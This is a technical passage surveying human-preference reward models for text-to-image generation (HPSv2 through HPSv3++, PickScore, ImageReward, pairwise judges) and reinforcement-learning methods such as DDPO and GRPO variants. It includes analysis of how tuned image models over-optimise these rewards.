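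Wu's team trained a version of HPSv2 with CLIP's text encoder frozen, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. With 400 test prompts, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The model can still take the prompt into account, because the frozen encoder gives each prompt its own vector and CLIP's original training had already taught it to match captions with images. The result suggests that nearly all of what HPSv2 learned from the rankings concerns how images look, and that its ability to judge how well an image matches its prompt comes mostly from CLIP.

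A more direct test of how much HPSv2 relies on the prompt would be to train the same image encoder on the same rankings without prompts and measure how far accuracy falls. The training code has an option for this. A test that needs no training is to score each pair of images with a prompt from another group. If HPSv2 still put most pairs in the right order, its scores would depend little on the prompt, and a text-to-image model could raise them on every prompt with the same changes of style.

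### HPSv2.1

In early 2024 Wu's team released a second checkpoint, HPSv2.1. They say they trained it on "higher quality datasets" but do not describe the data further. It is 0.8 to 1.6 points more accurate than HPSv2 on all three test sets. Its average scores for the same 22 text-to-image models also cover a range nearly four times as wide, from 14.51 to 31.34, compared with 23.55 to 27.86 under HPSv2.

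The two rows from the benchmark look very different on the new scale:

| Style of prompt | SDXL 0.9's lead over Stable Diffusion v1.4, HPSv2 | The same lead, HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Animation | 1.16 | 6.81 |
| Concept art | 1.02 | 6.49 |
| Painting | 0.94 | 6.06 |
| Photo | 0.02 | 1.78 |
| Average | 0.78 | 5.28 |

Wu and colleagues say that HPSv2 and HPSv2.1 scores cannot be compared directly. In their tables, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 falls from first under HPSv2 to fifth under HPSv2.1, while SDXL 0.9 with its refiner rises from second to first. Rescaling or shifting the HPSv2 scores could not convert them to HPSv2.1 scores, because it would leave the models in the same order.

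Accuracy depends only on the order of two scores, so a model's predictions can become far more confident without becoming much more accurate. If HPSv2.1 also has a temperature of 0.01, a gap of 5.28 points means a predicted preference of over 99% for SDXL. In the human study by Podell and colleagues, people chose SDXL without its refiner nearly five times as often as Stable Diffusion v1.5. If that ratio held when people chose between only those two models, SDXL would win about 82% of the time, which is more than the 69% implied by HPSv2's average gap but much less than HPSv2.1's figure. The comparison is rough because the model versions and prompts differ and both predictions come from averages, but it is a reason to be careful about reading HPSv2.1's large gaps as near-certainty.

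Because HPSv2.1 has a wider scale than HPSv2, switching to it makes the typical reward difference several times larger. Any penalty meant to balance the reward becomes correspondingly weaker relative to it, so the penalty's weight needs to be tuned again.

HPSv2 and HPSv2.1 are easy to confuse. The project's evaluation function uses HPSv2 by default, but its example for comparing several images of one prompt selects HPSv2.1. The *HPD-v2* benchmark in EvalScope, a public evaluation toolkit, shares its name with the 2023 dataset but reports HPSv2.1 scores. A model that averaged 28 on the project's benchmark prompts would beat all 22 models under HPSv2 but come eighth under HPSv2.1.

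## Other pairwise preference models and how to choose between rewards

HPSv2 is one of several preference models trained on people's choices between two images for the same prompt. Most use the same formula to relate scores to choices. They differ mainly in who made the choices and which images those people compared.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The formula that turns HPSv2's scores into predicted preferences comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r is an image's score, the predicted odds of preferring image A to image B are exp(r(A) − r(B)). Some papers write the training loss as a KL divergence and others as a likelihood, but *HPSv3* shows that both reduce to the loss used for HPSv2.

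The model assumes that all raters share one scale of quality, so it treats any disagreement between them as random noise. It also assumes that a choice depends only on the gap between the two scores, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the model predicts that 84% prefer A to C.

People may not choose this way. Suppose three raters look at three pictures of a lighthouse: a dramatic painting (A), a sharp photograph (B) and a plain drawing that includes everything in the prompt (C).

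| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer image A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To predict a 2/3 chance for each of these preferences, the Bradley–Terry model needs a score gap of ln 2, or 0.69, in each pair. But the gaps from A to B, B to C and C to A always add up to zero, so they cannot all be 0.69. The best fit gives all three images the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Three images that nobody could tell apart would also get equal scores, so the scores don't show that each rater had a clear favourite.

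### PickScore and ImageReward

PickScore starts from CLIP ViT-H/14, as HPSv2 does. Its training data, Pick-a-Pic, come from people who used a public web application to make pictures for themselves. They typed a prompt, saw two images and picked the one they liked better. *HPSv3* lists the dataset as having 584,000 pairs and 638,000 images, all generated by diffusion models.

These users had no annotation rule to follow. Someone who wanted two dogs on a red sofa could reject a beautifully lit picture of one dog, which HPSv2's annotators would have had to choose. The data do not record users' reasons. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Arena-T2I Hard* that PickScore mainly captures aesthetic appeal, because the choices were open-ended and CLIP's two separate encoders handle combinations of objects and attributes poorly.

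For ImageReward, trained annotators rated images made by diffusion models for prompt match and fidelity, then ranked the images for each prompt from best to worst. This gave about 137,000 pairs from 50,000 images. ImageReward starts from BLIP, an image–text model whose text encoder can attend to the image while processing the prompt, whereas CLIP encodes the image and prompt separately and compares only their final vectors.

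### HPSv3

HPSv3 (2025) replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). A small network on top turns Qwen2-VL-7B's output into a score. HPSv3 resizes images to about 448 by 448 pixels, four times the area of HPSv2's input.

HPSv3's dataset, HPDv3, has 1.08 million images and covers a wider range of quality than the older datasets. It includes Midjourney pictures, images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev, and 57,759 high-quality photographs. The HPSv3 team chose the photographs with an aesthetic predictor similar to LAION's, but retrained on 20,000 images of their own. They had found that LAION's version strongly favoured oil paintings, which fits the results of Taylor and colleagues on WikiArt.

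For the Midjourney pictures, the team used the selections of Midjourney users. For the rest, between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair. Before starting, each annotator had to match professional artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Annotators had written instructions to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics together and not to consider the prompt alone.

The team trained HPSv3 only on those annotated pairs with a confidence level above 95%. This removes careless labels, but also pairs on which people's tastes really differ. The remaining data therefore fit the assumption of one shared scale better than the public's preferences would.

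HPSv3 also predicts an uncertainty for each score, treating r as a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ. It averages the Bradley–Terry formula over both images' distributions, so a large spread moves the prediction towards 50%. The model cannot produce the lighthouse cycle, because the image with the higher mean always has more than a 50% chance of being preferred. In the team's tests, predicting uncertainty raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.2 points.

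### Accuracy across datasets

The HPSv3 team tested several scorers on four sets of human choices:

| Scorer | HPD v2 | HPDv3 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 65.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| Aesthetic Score | 76.8% | 59.9% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
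| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 65.1% | 48.6% | 60.8% | 57.1% |

HPSv2's accuracy is 18 points lower on HPDv3 than on its own test set. ImageReward does slightly worse on HPDv3 than the Aesthetic Score, which doesn't take the prompt as input. Among the older scorers, PickScore is best on Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2 is best on HPD v2, so high accuracy may depend as much on the test set as on the scorer.

HPSv3 leads in every column, but each column tests it on a dataset that also supplied some of its training pairs. Those 1.5 million pairs include 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPD v2 and 120,000 from ImageReward.

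Two further experiments help explain HPSv3's lead on HPDv3. HPSv3's network reached 66.6% on HPDv3 when trained on HPD v2 alone, hardly better than HPSv2. CLIP ViT-H/14 reached 63.5% when trained under the same conditions as HPSv3. Neither the larger network nor the new data helped much alone, but together they reached 76.9%.

Scorers rank whole text-to-image models more accurately than they rank single pairs of images, because errors on single pairs partly average out. The team compared each scorer's ranking of the models with a human ranking. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.76 for the Aesthetic Score.

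### One training set-up with four rewards

A preference model's accuracy on existing images does not show what happens when a text-to-image model is trained to increase its score. The HPSv3 paper therefore fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 once each with ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 as the reward, using DanceGRPO. This reinforcement-learning method generates several images per prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. All four runs used the same default settings and lasted 300 iterations.

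The team reported that all four rewards improved the images. The model tuned on HPSv2 often added meaningless accessories, objects the prompt did not mention, and decorative spots of light. The model tuned on HPSv3 did this much less and produced more natural colours and smoother lighting.

This evidence is weak because it consists of sample images that HPSv3's own developers judged. The HPSv2 run may also simply have moved further from the base model in the same number of iterations.

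In a related experiment, the team used each scorer to pick the best of four generators for a prompt, and then to pick the best image over several rounds of adding noise and regenerating. In a study of 100 images, people preferred the images picked with HPSv3 to those picked with ImageReward 87% of the time.

HPSv3 can also be over-optimised. Ban and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone for 1,000 steps. To measure prompt faithfulness, they split each prompt into yes/no questions and had a vision-language model answer them. This model had agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 test questions. The HPSv3 score rose by 33%, while the share of prompt requirements that the images met fell by roughly 14%. The 33% is hard to interpret because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero, but the fall in faithfulness is a real loss for anyone who needs images to follow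 the prompt.

### HPSv3++ and scores that depend on the training stage

All the scorers described so far use one fixed rule for every generator and every stage of tuning. *HPSv3++* (June 2026) argues that this is a mistake. Newer generators make images unlike those in the scorer's training data, and tuning increases the difference. The images also become more like each other during tuning, which makes them harder to rank. In one tuning run, the spread of HPSv3's scores within a group of images fell from 1.07 to 0.82.

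HPSv3++ therefore has two extra inputs:

r(image, prompt | c, t)

Here c is the generator's capability, which a small network estimates from the images, and t is how far the tuning run has progressed, which the developer supplies. The team also collected 212,000 new pairs from Qwen-Image, a more capable generator. For each prompt, annotators saw six images from the same generator, as in a tuning run, and picked the best and worst, once for prompt match and once for looks.

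Accuracy on HPDv3 rose from 76.9% to 86.7%. It fell slightly on the older ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic sets, to 66.0% and 70.5%. The team also tuned Qwen-Image with each scorer and showed the results for 100 prompts to 12 annotators, who preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. The team used aggressive settings for this comparison and says the visual difference was less obvious with milder ones.

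The team also points out that the spread of HPSv3++'s scores grows during tuning, while HPSv3's shrinks. This evidence is less convincing, because the training loss includes the term −ln(1 + spread), which encourages a wide spread. When the team kept a set of SDXL images fixed and changed only t, the spread still rose from 1.24 to 1.60. Many tuning methods also divide each group's rewards by their spread, so stretching all the scores equally would have no effect on training.

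SDXL's GenEval score fell modestly less when it was tuned with the newer HPSv3++ than with HPSv3. GenEval is a benchmark that checks whether an image has the right objects, counts, colours and positions. Between steps 100 and 500 of tuning, the score fell from 0.871 to 0.803 with HPSv3 and from 0.873 to 0.831 with HPSv3++.

### Rich images and misread prompts

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, raise a different objection. A short prompt describes only part of a good picture, and they argue that a scorer built on text match gives lower scores to images with more detail than the prompt mentions. They approximate CLIP similarity as

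S / √(T · (S + E))

where S is the information that the image and text share, T is the information in the text, and E is the extra information in the image. If S and T are both 4, raising E from 5 to 12 lowers the result from 0.67 to 0.50, though the image still contains everything in the prompt.

To test this, they had language models add detail to 800 prompts and compared images from the original and the detailed versions:

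| Score | Stable Diffusion v1.5, original → detailed | SDXL, original → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.336 → 0.309 | 0.367 → 0.338 |
| ImageReward | 0.188 → −0.078 | 0.719 → 0.687 |
| HPSv2 | 0.267 → 0.264 | 0.272 → 0.271 |
| PickScore | 20.69 → 20.40 | 21.85 → 21.79 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.88 → 6.17 | 6.45 → 6.86 |

Every scorer that uses the prompt gave the detailed images a lower average score. For HPSv2 the drop is small. If its temperature is 0.01, a drop of 0.001 on SDXL means the model predicts a 48% chance that people prefer the detailed image. Ba and colleagues report no human votes on these images, so the lower scores might sometimes be correct.

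Their remedy is the ICT (image-contained-text) score. Its training target rises with CLIP similarity only up to a threshold, beyond which extra detail in the image does not lower the target. A second model, HP, scores the image without the prompt, and the combined reward is the product of the two scores.

The ICT model ranked the detailed images first in 100% of test pairs, but Ba and colleagues had labelled those images as best in advance. On pairs that people had chosen between, its accuracy was 64.7%, below HPSv2 at 67.0% and PickScore at 74.8%. Better support comes from a study in which ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo tuned on the combined reward over the untuned model 67% of the time, and over a version tuned on PickScore 71% of the time.

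Scorers can also fail to detect that an image contradicts its prompt. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, gave scorers an image with one correct and one incorrect caption and measured how often the correct caption scored higher, which would be 50% of the time by chance.

| Test | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
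| Spatial relations (CVBench) | 51.8% | 51.7% | 48.9% | 79.1% |
| Object positions (WhatsUp) | 52.0% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 85.9% |
| Same objects, different arrangement (Winoground) | 56.8% | 54.6% | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Counting (CVBench) | 55.6% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 62.7% |
| Spotting an added object or attribute (SugarCrepe) | 96.1% | 81.6% | 91.9% | 79.9% |

HPSv2 does no better than chance at judging whether objects are positioned as the caption describes, but it is good at detecting when a caption mentions something absent from the image. A text-to-image model tuned on it would therefore get almost no signal for placing a boat to the left of a lighthouse when the prompt asks for that.

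The test is somewhat unfair to these scorers, because their scores are not meant to be compared across prompts. A scorer that always scored "left" above "right" would get 50% even if it could detect position to some extent. But plain CLIP, which was trained to compare captions, gets only 53.5% and 48.9% on the two spatial tests, so HPSv2 probably inherited much of the weakness from CLIP.

Su and colleagues also found that preference training weakens a vision-language model's existing abilities. When they trained Qwen3-2B, a small model of this type, on ImageReward's data, its average on the caption tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. Adding about 37,000 pairs, each with one image and two captions, brought the average back to 85.3% without reducing accuracy on human preferences. They report a larger drop for HPSv3, but they compared it with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while the HPSv3 team says it started from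 Qwen2-VL-7B.

### Pairwise judges

A pairwise judge takes both images as input and outputs which is better. It can compare details directly, and because it does not have to give each image a fixed score, it can represent a preference cycle like the one in the lighthouse example. UnifiedReward-Think, for example, is a vision-language model that generates written reasoning before it chooses.

Ranking images by pairwise comparison takes more evaluations than scoring each one separately. A scorer needs eight evaluations to rank eight images and 64 to rank 64, while a judge that compares every pair needs 28 and 2,016. A knockout tournament of 64 images needs only 63 comparisons, but it finds a winner without ranking the rest. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the winner can also depend on which images are paired first. Written reasoning adds computation to each comparison, and Su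 and colleagues found UnifiedReward-Think substantially slower than the scorers.

The order of the images can also affect the answer. Suppose a judge gives A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first, and gives B a 60% chance when B comes first. The second result means a 40% chance for A, so the average over both orders is 55%. Averaging corrects a constant bias towards the first position, but takes twice as many model evaluations.

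A pairwise judge has no absolute scale, so an image that wins 80% of its comparisons may be excellent or may have been compared with poor images. Developers can compare every image with the same reference, or use win rates within a group as a training signal. Using the judge to rate single images is a poor substitute. When Su and colleagues did this with UnifiedReward-Think, its accuracy on ImageReward's test set was 53.6%, barely above guessing.

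### Choosing a reward

Published accuracy is a useful first filter, but a small test on the developer's own images is more informative. With 400 human choices and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 2.3 points. Such a test can detect a gap like the one between HPSv2 and HPSv3 on HPDv3, but not a difference of one or two points.

The method used to steer the image model also limits the choice of reward. Some methods need a differentiable reward, which lets a program calculate how a small change in each pixel would change the score. A judge that writes its answer in words does not allow this calculation. HPSv3 does, but its seven billion parameters take up a lot of memory.

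A held-out reward should share as little as possible with the training reward. PickScore is a weak check on a model trained with HPSv2, since both rewards start from CLIP ViT-H/14. ImageReward has a different backbone but is less accurate on modern images. HPSv3's training data comes partly from the datasets used to train all three, so it is not fully independent of any of them. Its licence also prohibits commercial use.

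In the table, the number of parameters gives a rough idea of the cost of scoring one image.

| Reward | Sees the prompt | Input size (pixels) | Cost | Differentiable | Known bias | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | No | 224 × 224 | About 0.3 billion parameters | Yes | Conventional, recognisable scenes | Comparing looks within one subject and style |
| ImageReward | Yes | 224 × 224 | About 0.5 billion | Yes | Low scores for extra detail; weak on newer images | Second opinion on a run that used a CLIP-based reward |
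| PickScore | Yes | 224 × 224 | About 1 billion | Yes | Strong colours when optimised | Cheap scoring of prompts that users write |
| HPSv2 and HPSv2.1 | Yes | 224 × 224 | About 1 billion | Yes | Looks over prompt; added ornaments and lights | Cheap reward for Stable Diffusion v1.5 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | About 448 × 448 | 7 billion | Yes, with much memory | Polish over prompt when optimised | Ranking images from SDXL and newer generators |
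| HPSv3++ | Yes | Variable | 8 billion | Yes, with much memory | Spread of scores depends on the stage entered | Long tuning runs on newer generators |
| Pairwise judge | Yes | Depends on the model | High, and grows with the number of pairs | Usually not | Order of the images | Final comparison of two tuned models |

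## Steering with scores and rankings alone

A reward can steer a text-to-image model even when nobody can calculate how its score changes with each pixel. Some methods need only the score, and others need only to know which of two images ranks higher. Some of these methods leave the model unchanged and choose among its images or rewrite its prompts, while the rest change the weights of the denoising network. Several of the best-known experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4, a close relative of v1.5, so their exact numbers may not hold for v1.5.

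### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling works for images as it does for text. A developer generates n images for one prompt from different starting noise and keeps the one with the highest score. For n = 16, the KL divergence from the base model is at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats.

Unlike training the weights, best-of-16 also limits how common any kind of image can become. An image can win only if it is among the 16 drawn, so selection can make any kind of image at most 16 times as common as it was. If one base image in 1,000 has an ugly fault that raises the reward, at most 16 selected images in 1,000 will have it.

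The gain from each extra image also shrinks as n grows. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 images scores on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 64 scores 2.3 above and the best of 256 scores 2.8 above. Each fourfold increase in n adds about half a standard deviation.

Best-of-n can also supply training images. In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) generated pools of 16, 64 or 256 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion and trained on the eight best and eight worst from each pool. The reward rose faster with larger pools, but *DanceGRPO* leaves this step optional because generating so many images is slow.

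### Rewriting the prompt

Adding style words to a prompt, as many users of Stable Diffusion do, can make the pictures more attractive. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a small language model called Promptist to do this automatically. It started from GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. They first trained it to imitate 90,000 prompts from Lexica, a website where people share prompts, and then improved it by reinforcement learning with this reward:

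reward = A(new) − A(original) + min(20 · CLIP − 5.6, 0) − 0.2 · ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

A(new) and A(original) are the Aesthetic Scores of images made from the rewritten prompt y and the user's prompt x. CLIP is the similarity between the new image and the user's prompt. The last term is a KL penalty that keeps the rewriter π close to π₀, its state after the imitation stage.

The CLIP term is zero at a similarity of 0.28 or more, so an image that matches the prompt well enough earns nothing for matching it better. At 0.26 the term is −0.4, and the rewrite must gain 0.4 points of Aesthetic Score to break even. On prompts from DiffusionDB, the collection of user prompts described earlier, the averages were:

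| Prompt | Aesthetic Score | CLIP similarity to the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| User's own, without style words | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| User's own, with style words | 5.87 | 0.26 |
| Promptist after imitation only | 6.15 | 0.25 |
| Promptist after reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 0.26 |

Imitation alone produced most of the gain on these prompts. Reinforcement learning helped more on COCO captions, which look less like the Lexica prompts, raising the average improvement in reward from 0.28 to 0.48.

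Three annotators generally preferred images from the rewritten prompts to images from the users' plain prompts. Their preference was weaker when the comparison images came from prompts that people had improved by hand.

The rewrites also show what the Aesthetic Score favours. For "A rabbit is wearing a space suit", Promptist added "digital Art", the name of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski and a reference to ArtStation, a portfolio site for artists. A user who wanted a photograph would get a painting. Hao and colleagues attribute these additions to the Lexica prompts, most of which name an artist, but the reward did little to discourage them. The KL penalty doesn't prevent the change in style, because it measures how far the rewriter has moved from its starting point, and a few added words can alter the images completely.

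### DDPO

Changing the weights allows larger gains. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduces denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats each denoising step as a decision. The network takes the prompt c, the step number t and the noisy latent zₜ as input, and the decision is the next latent zₜ₋₁. The model receives a reward only for the finished image x.

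For this to work, the sampler must add a little random noise at every step, unlike the deterministic DDIM sampler. The next latent then follows a normal distribution around a mean μₜ that the network computes, and its probability has an exact formula. The policy gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights, is

∇J = E [ r(x, c) · Σₜ ∇ ln q(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ, c) ]

where J is the average reward and q is the model being tuned. If sₜ is the size of the added noise, each term of the sum is

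∇ ln q(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ, c) = (zₜ₋₁ − μₜ) · ∇μₜ / sₜ²

The difference zₜ₋₁ − μₜ is the random noise added at that step. If the finished image scores well, the update moves the network's mean in the direction of that noise, and if it scores badly, in the opposite direction. Black and colleagues first subtract each prompt's average reward and divide by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards, so "well" means better than usual for that prompt.

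One round of training uses 256 images. To make four updates from each round, the more effective version of DDPO multiplies each term by the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one. It stops pushing the probability further once this ratio has moved by 0.01%.

For the Aesthetic Score run, Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. Tuning changed the model's output from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. For the prompt "wolf", the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 scored images. The drawing style also spread to animals outside the training list and, to a lesser degree, to objects such as toasters. This spread would be expected if the reward pulls every image in the same direction, as the formula for the Aesthetic Score suggests.

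Black and colleagues measured success with the same score they had trained on, so the rise of 0.68 points does not show that people would prefer the drawings. They also chose the checkpoint for the published pictures by eye, taking the last one before the images began to deteriorate.

Other rewards led to more obvious failures. To reward correct counts of animals, Black and colleagues had LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe each image and compared the description with the prompt. The tuned model began to write the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. DDPO had no access to LLaVA's internals, so hiding a reward's gradient does not stop a model from learning to exploit the reward's errors.

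Only one of their experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.5. They tuned the model on four prompts with ImageReward and used the Aesthetic Score as a held-out reward. Within 25,000 scored images, the Aesthetic Score for the prompt "four wolves in the park" had begun to fall, which they took as a mild sign of over-optimisation.

### DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO

DDPO keeps a running average of the reward for each prompt, which works best when the same prompts return many times. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training, needs no such history. It generates a group of images for one prompt, scores them, and turns each score into an advantage:

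advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update raises the probability of the denoising steps that led to images with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. As in DDPO, a limit on the probability ratio keeps each update small.

DanceGRPO applies this to diffusion models and to the newer flow-matching models, which learn the direction from noise to image. All images in a group start from the same noise and diverge because the sampler is random. Xue and colleagues trained on more than 10,000 prompts. They left out the KL penalty because it made little difference to their results, so the training objective had no term to keep the model close to the base model.

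They used HPSv2.1 as the reward, alone or together with CLIP similarity, on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and on FLUX.1-dev, a stronger model from 2024:

| Model and reward | HPSv2.1 | CLIP similarity | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, untuned | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.202 | 0.421 |
| with HPSv2.1 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.521 |
| with HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.215 | 0.522 |
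| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| with HPSv2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| with HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |

The tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 scores 36.5 on the scale used in the HPSv2 project's tables, where the best of 22 models scores 31.3. Tuning is unlikely to have made a model from 2022 better than all of them, and Xue and colleagues say that training on HPSv2.1 alone tends to produce unnatural, "oily" images.

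The other measures did not reveal this on Stable Diffusion v1.4, where all three rose, but on FLUX.1-dev, CLIP similarity and GenEval fell. The weaker model probably had many simple errors that any sensible reward would help correct, while the stronger one had more existing ability that training could damage. Adding CLIP similarity as a second reward reversed both declines on FLUX.1-dev and made the images look more natural, but lowered the HPSv2.1 score. Xue and colleagues add the two rewards' advantages rather than their raw scores, which are on different scales.

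On Stable Diffusion, with HPSv2.1 as the reward, DanceGRPO reached 0.365, DDPO 0.297, and ReFL, which backpropagates through the reward, 0.357. This ranks the methods by how much they raise the score, so a developer who worries about oily images might prefer one that raises it less.

*Flow-GRPO* (2025) applies the same idea to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model. Such models normally add no new noise during sampling, so the method first converts the sampler into a noisy one that should produce the same distribution of images. Each group has 24 images, and training uses 10 denoising steps instead of the 40 used for evaluation, to save time. Unlike DanceGRPO, it keeps a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01 for the PickScore reward and 0.04 for GenEval and for writing text in images.

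According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Flow-GRPO raised GenEval from 0.63 to 0.95 and PickScore from 21.72 to 23.31. The survey also lists faster successors, including AWM, which matches these results in an eighth of the time or less. Flow-GRPO remains a standard baseline, for example in *Flow-DPPO* (2026) and *MEND* (2026).

### How trivial gaps become strong signals

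Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a side effect. Suppose four images of a lighthouse score 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304. Their mean is 0.3025 and their standard deviation is 0.00112, so the advantage of the best image is

(0.304 − 0.3025) / 0.00112 ≈ 1.34

A group with gaps 20 times as large gets exactly the same advantages:

| Scores | Advantages | HPSv2's predicted preference for the best over the worst |
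|---|---|---|
| 0.301, 0.302, 0.303, 0.304 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 57% |
| 0.24, 0.26, 0.28, 0.30 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | over 99% |

The last column assumes a temperature of 0.01, as before. In the first group, HPSv2 predicts only slightly more than a 50% chance that the best image would be preferred to the worst, yet GRPO reinforces the best image as strongly as it does in the second group.

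In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an illusory advantage and argue that it causes over-optimisation. For a fixed gap between two scores, the size of the update is inversely proportional to the standard deviation.

Amplifying small score gaps pushes a run in one particular wrong direction when the reward has a consistent bias. If the gaps were pure noise, the pushes from thousands of groups would mostly cancel out. But if slightly stronger colours always add 0.001 to the score, and the images in a group differ in little else, GRPO turns that bias into a full-strength push every time. The effect may also grow during training. In the HPSv3++ team's tuning run, the shrinking spread of HPSv3's scores would make the same gap count for 30% more.

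Wang and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, using HPSv2 as the reward. The score kept rising, but at around step 160 the images collapsed and became severely over-saturated. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores single images, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. They report that HPSv2 gives more tightly clustered scores than UnifiedReward, which fits their explanation, but the two rewards also differ in other ways, such as their data and networks.

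### Whether win rates solve the problem

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so dividing by their standard deviation no longer magnifies trivial differences in reward.

The arithmetic does not support this argument, because Pref-GRPO normalises the win rates as well. If the judge ranks the four lighthouse images in the same order as before, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.373, and the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Ranking four nearly identical images would therefore produce as strong a signal as ranking four obviously different ones. Even picking the winner of each pair at random would usually produce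 advantages of ordinary size.

Win rates do change the signal when the gaps between scores are uneven. If the scores are 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.330, ordinary GRPO gives the last image an advantage of 1.73, and win rates reduce this to 1.34. In groups of eight, the size used in the experiments, a single outlier can reach 2.65 with raw scores, while a full ranking limits the top image to 1.53. An image that gets an extreme score, for example by exploiting the reward model, therefore has less influence. Win rates can also reflect a preference cycle like the one in the earlier lighthouse example. Those three images win equally often, so a group of only those three would give no signal.

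Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates and trained on those, which helps separate the effect of win rates from the effect of a better judge. The table includes their own benchmark, UniGenBench, in which a vision-language model checks whether images meet the requirements of 600 prompts.

| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic Score |
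|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Converting the scores to win rates added 0.70 points on UniGenBench, and switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.14. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on relative preferences is the main stabilising factor, but in their results the judge seems to matter far more than the conversion for following the prompt. Their sample images show much less of the dark style after the conversion, so win rates do seem to help with that fault, perhaps by limiting outliers.

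Pref-GRPO therefore appears to delay over-optimisation without removing its cause. The images did not visibly deteriorate in the longer runs, but the judge may have biases that an even longer run would expose. The method is practical at this scale, although computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 with eight images per group, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with 16 images. It also tolerates errors well, since the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92 when Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the judge's decisions at random.

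Checking a run with held-out rewards can fail to reveal that its images have collapsed. In the run in the HPSv2 row, the images collapsed while PickScore and the Aesthetic Score both rose, and only the two benchmarks that check image content fell.

### The KL-regularised objective

Most attempts to restrain these methods start from one objective. It rewards high scores and charges for distance from the base model p:

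maximise over q: E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

The number β sets the strength of the KL penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

q\*(x | c) = p(x | c) · exp(r(x, c) / β) / Z(c)

Z(c) is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's images for the prompt, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why q\* is the best choice, one can rewrite the objective as

β ln Z(c) − β · KL(q ‖ q\*)

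The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q equals q\*.

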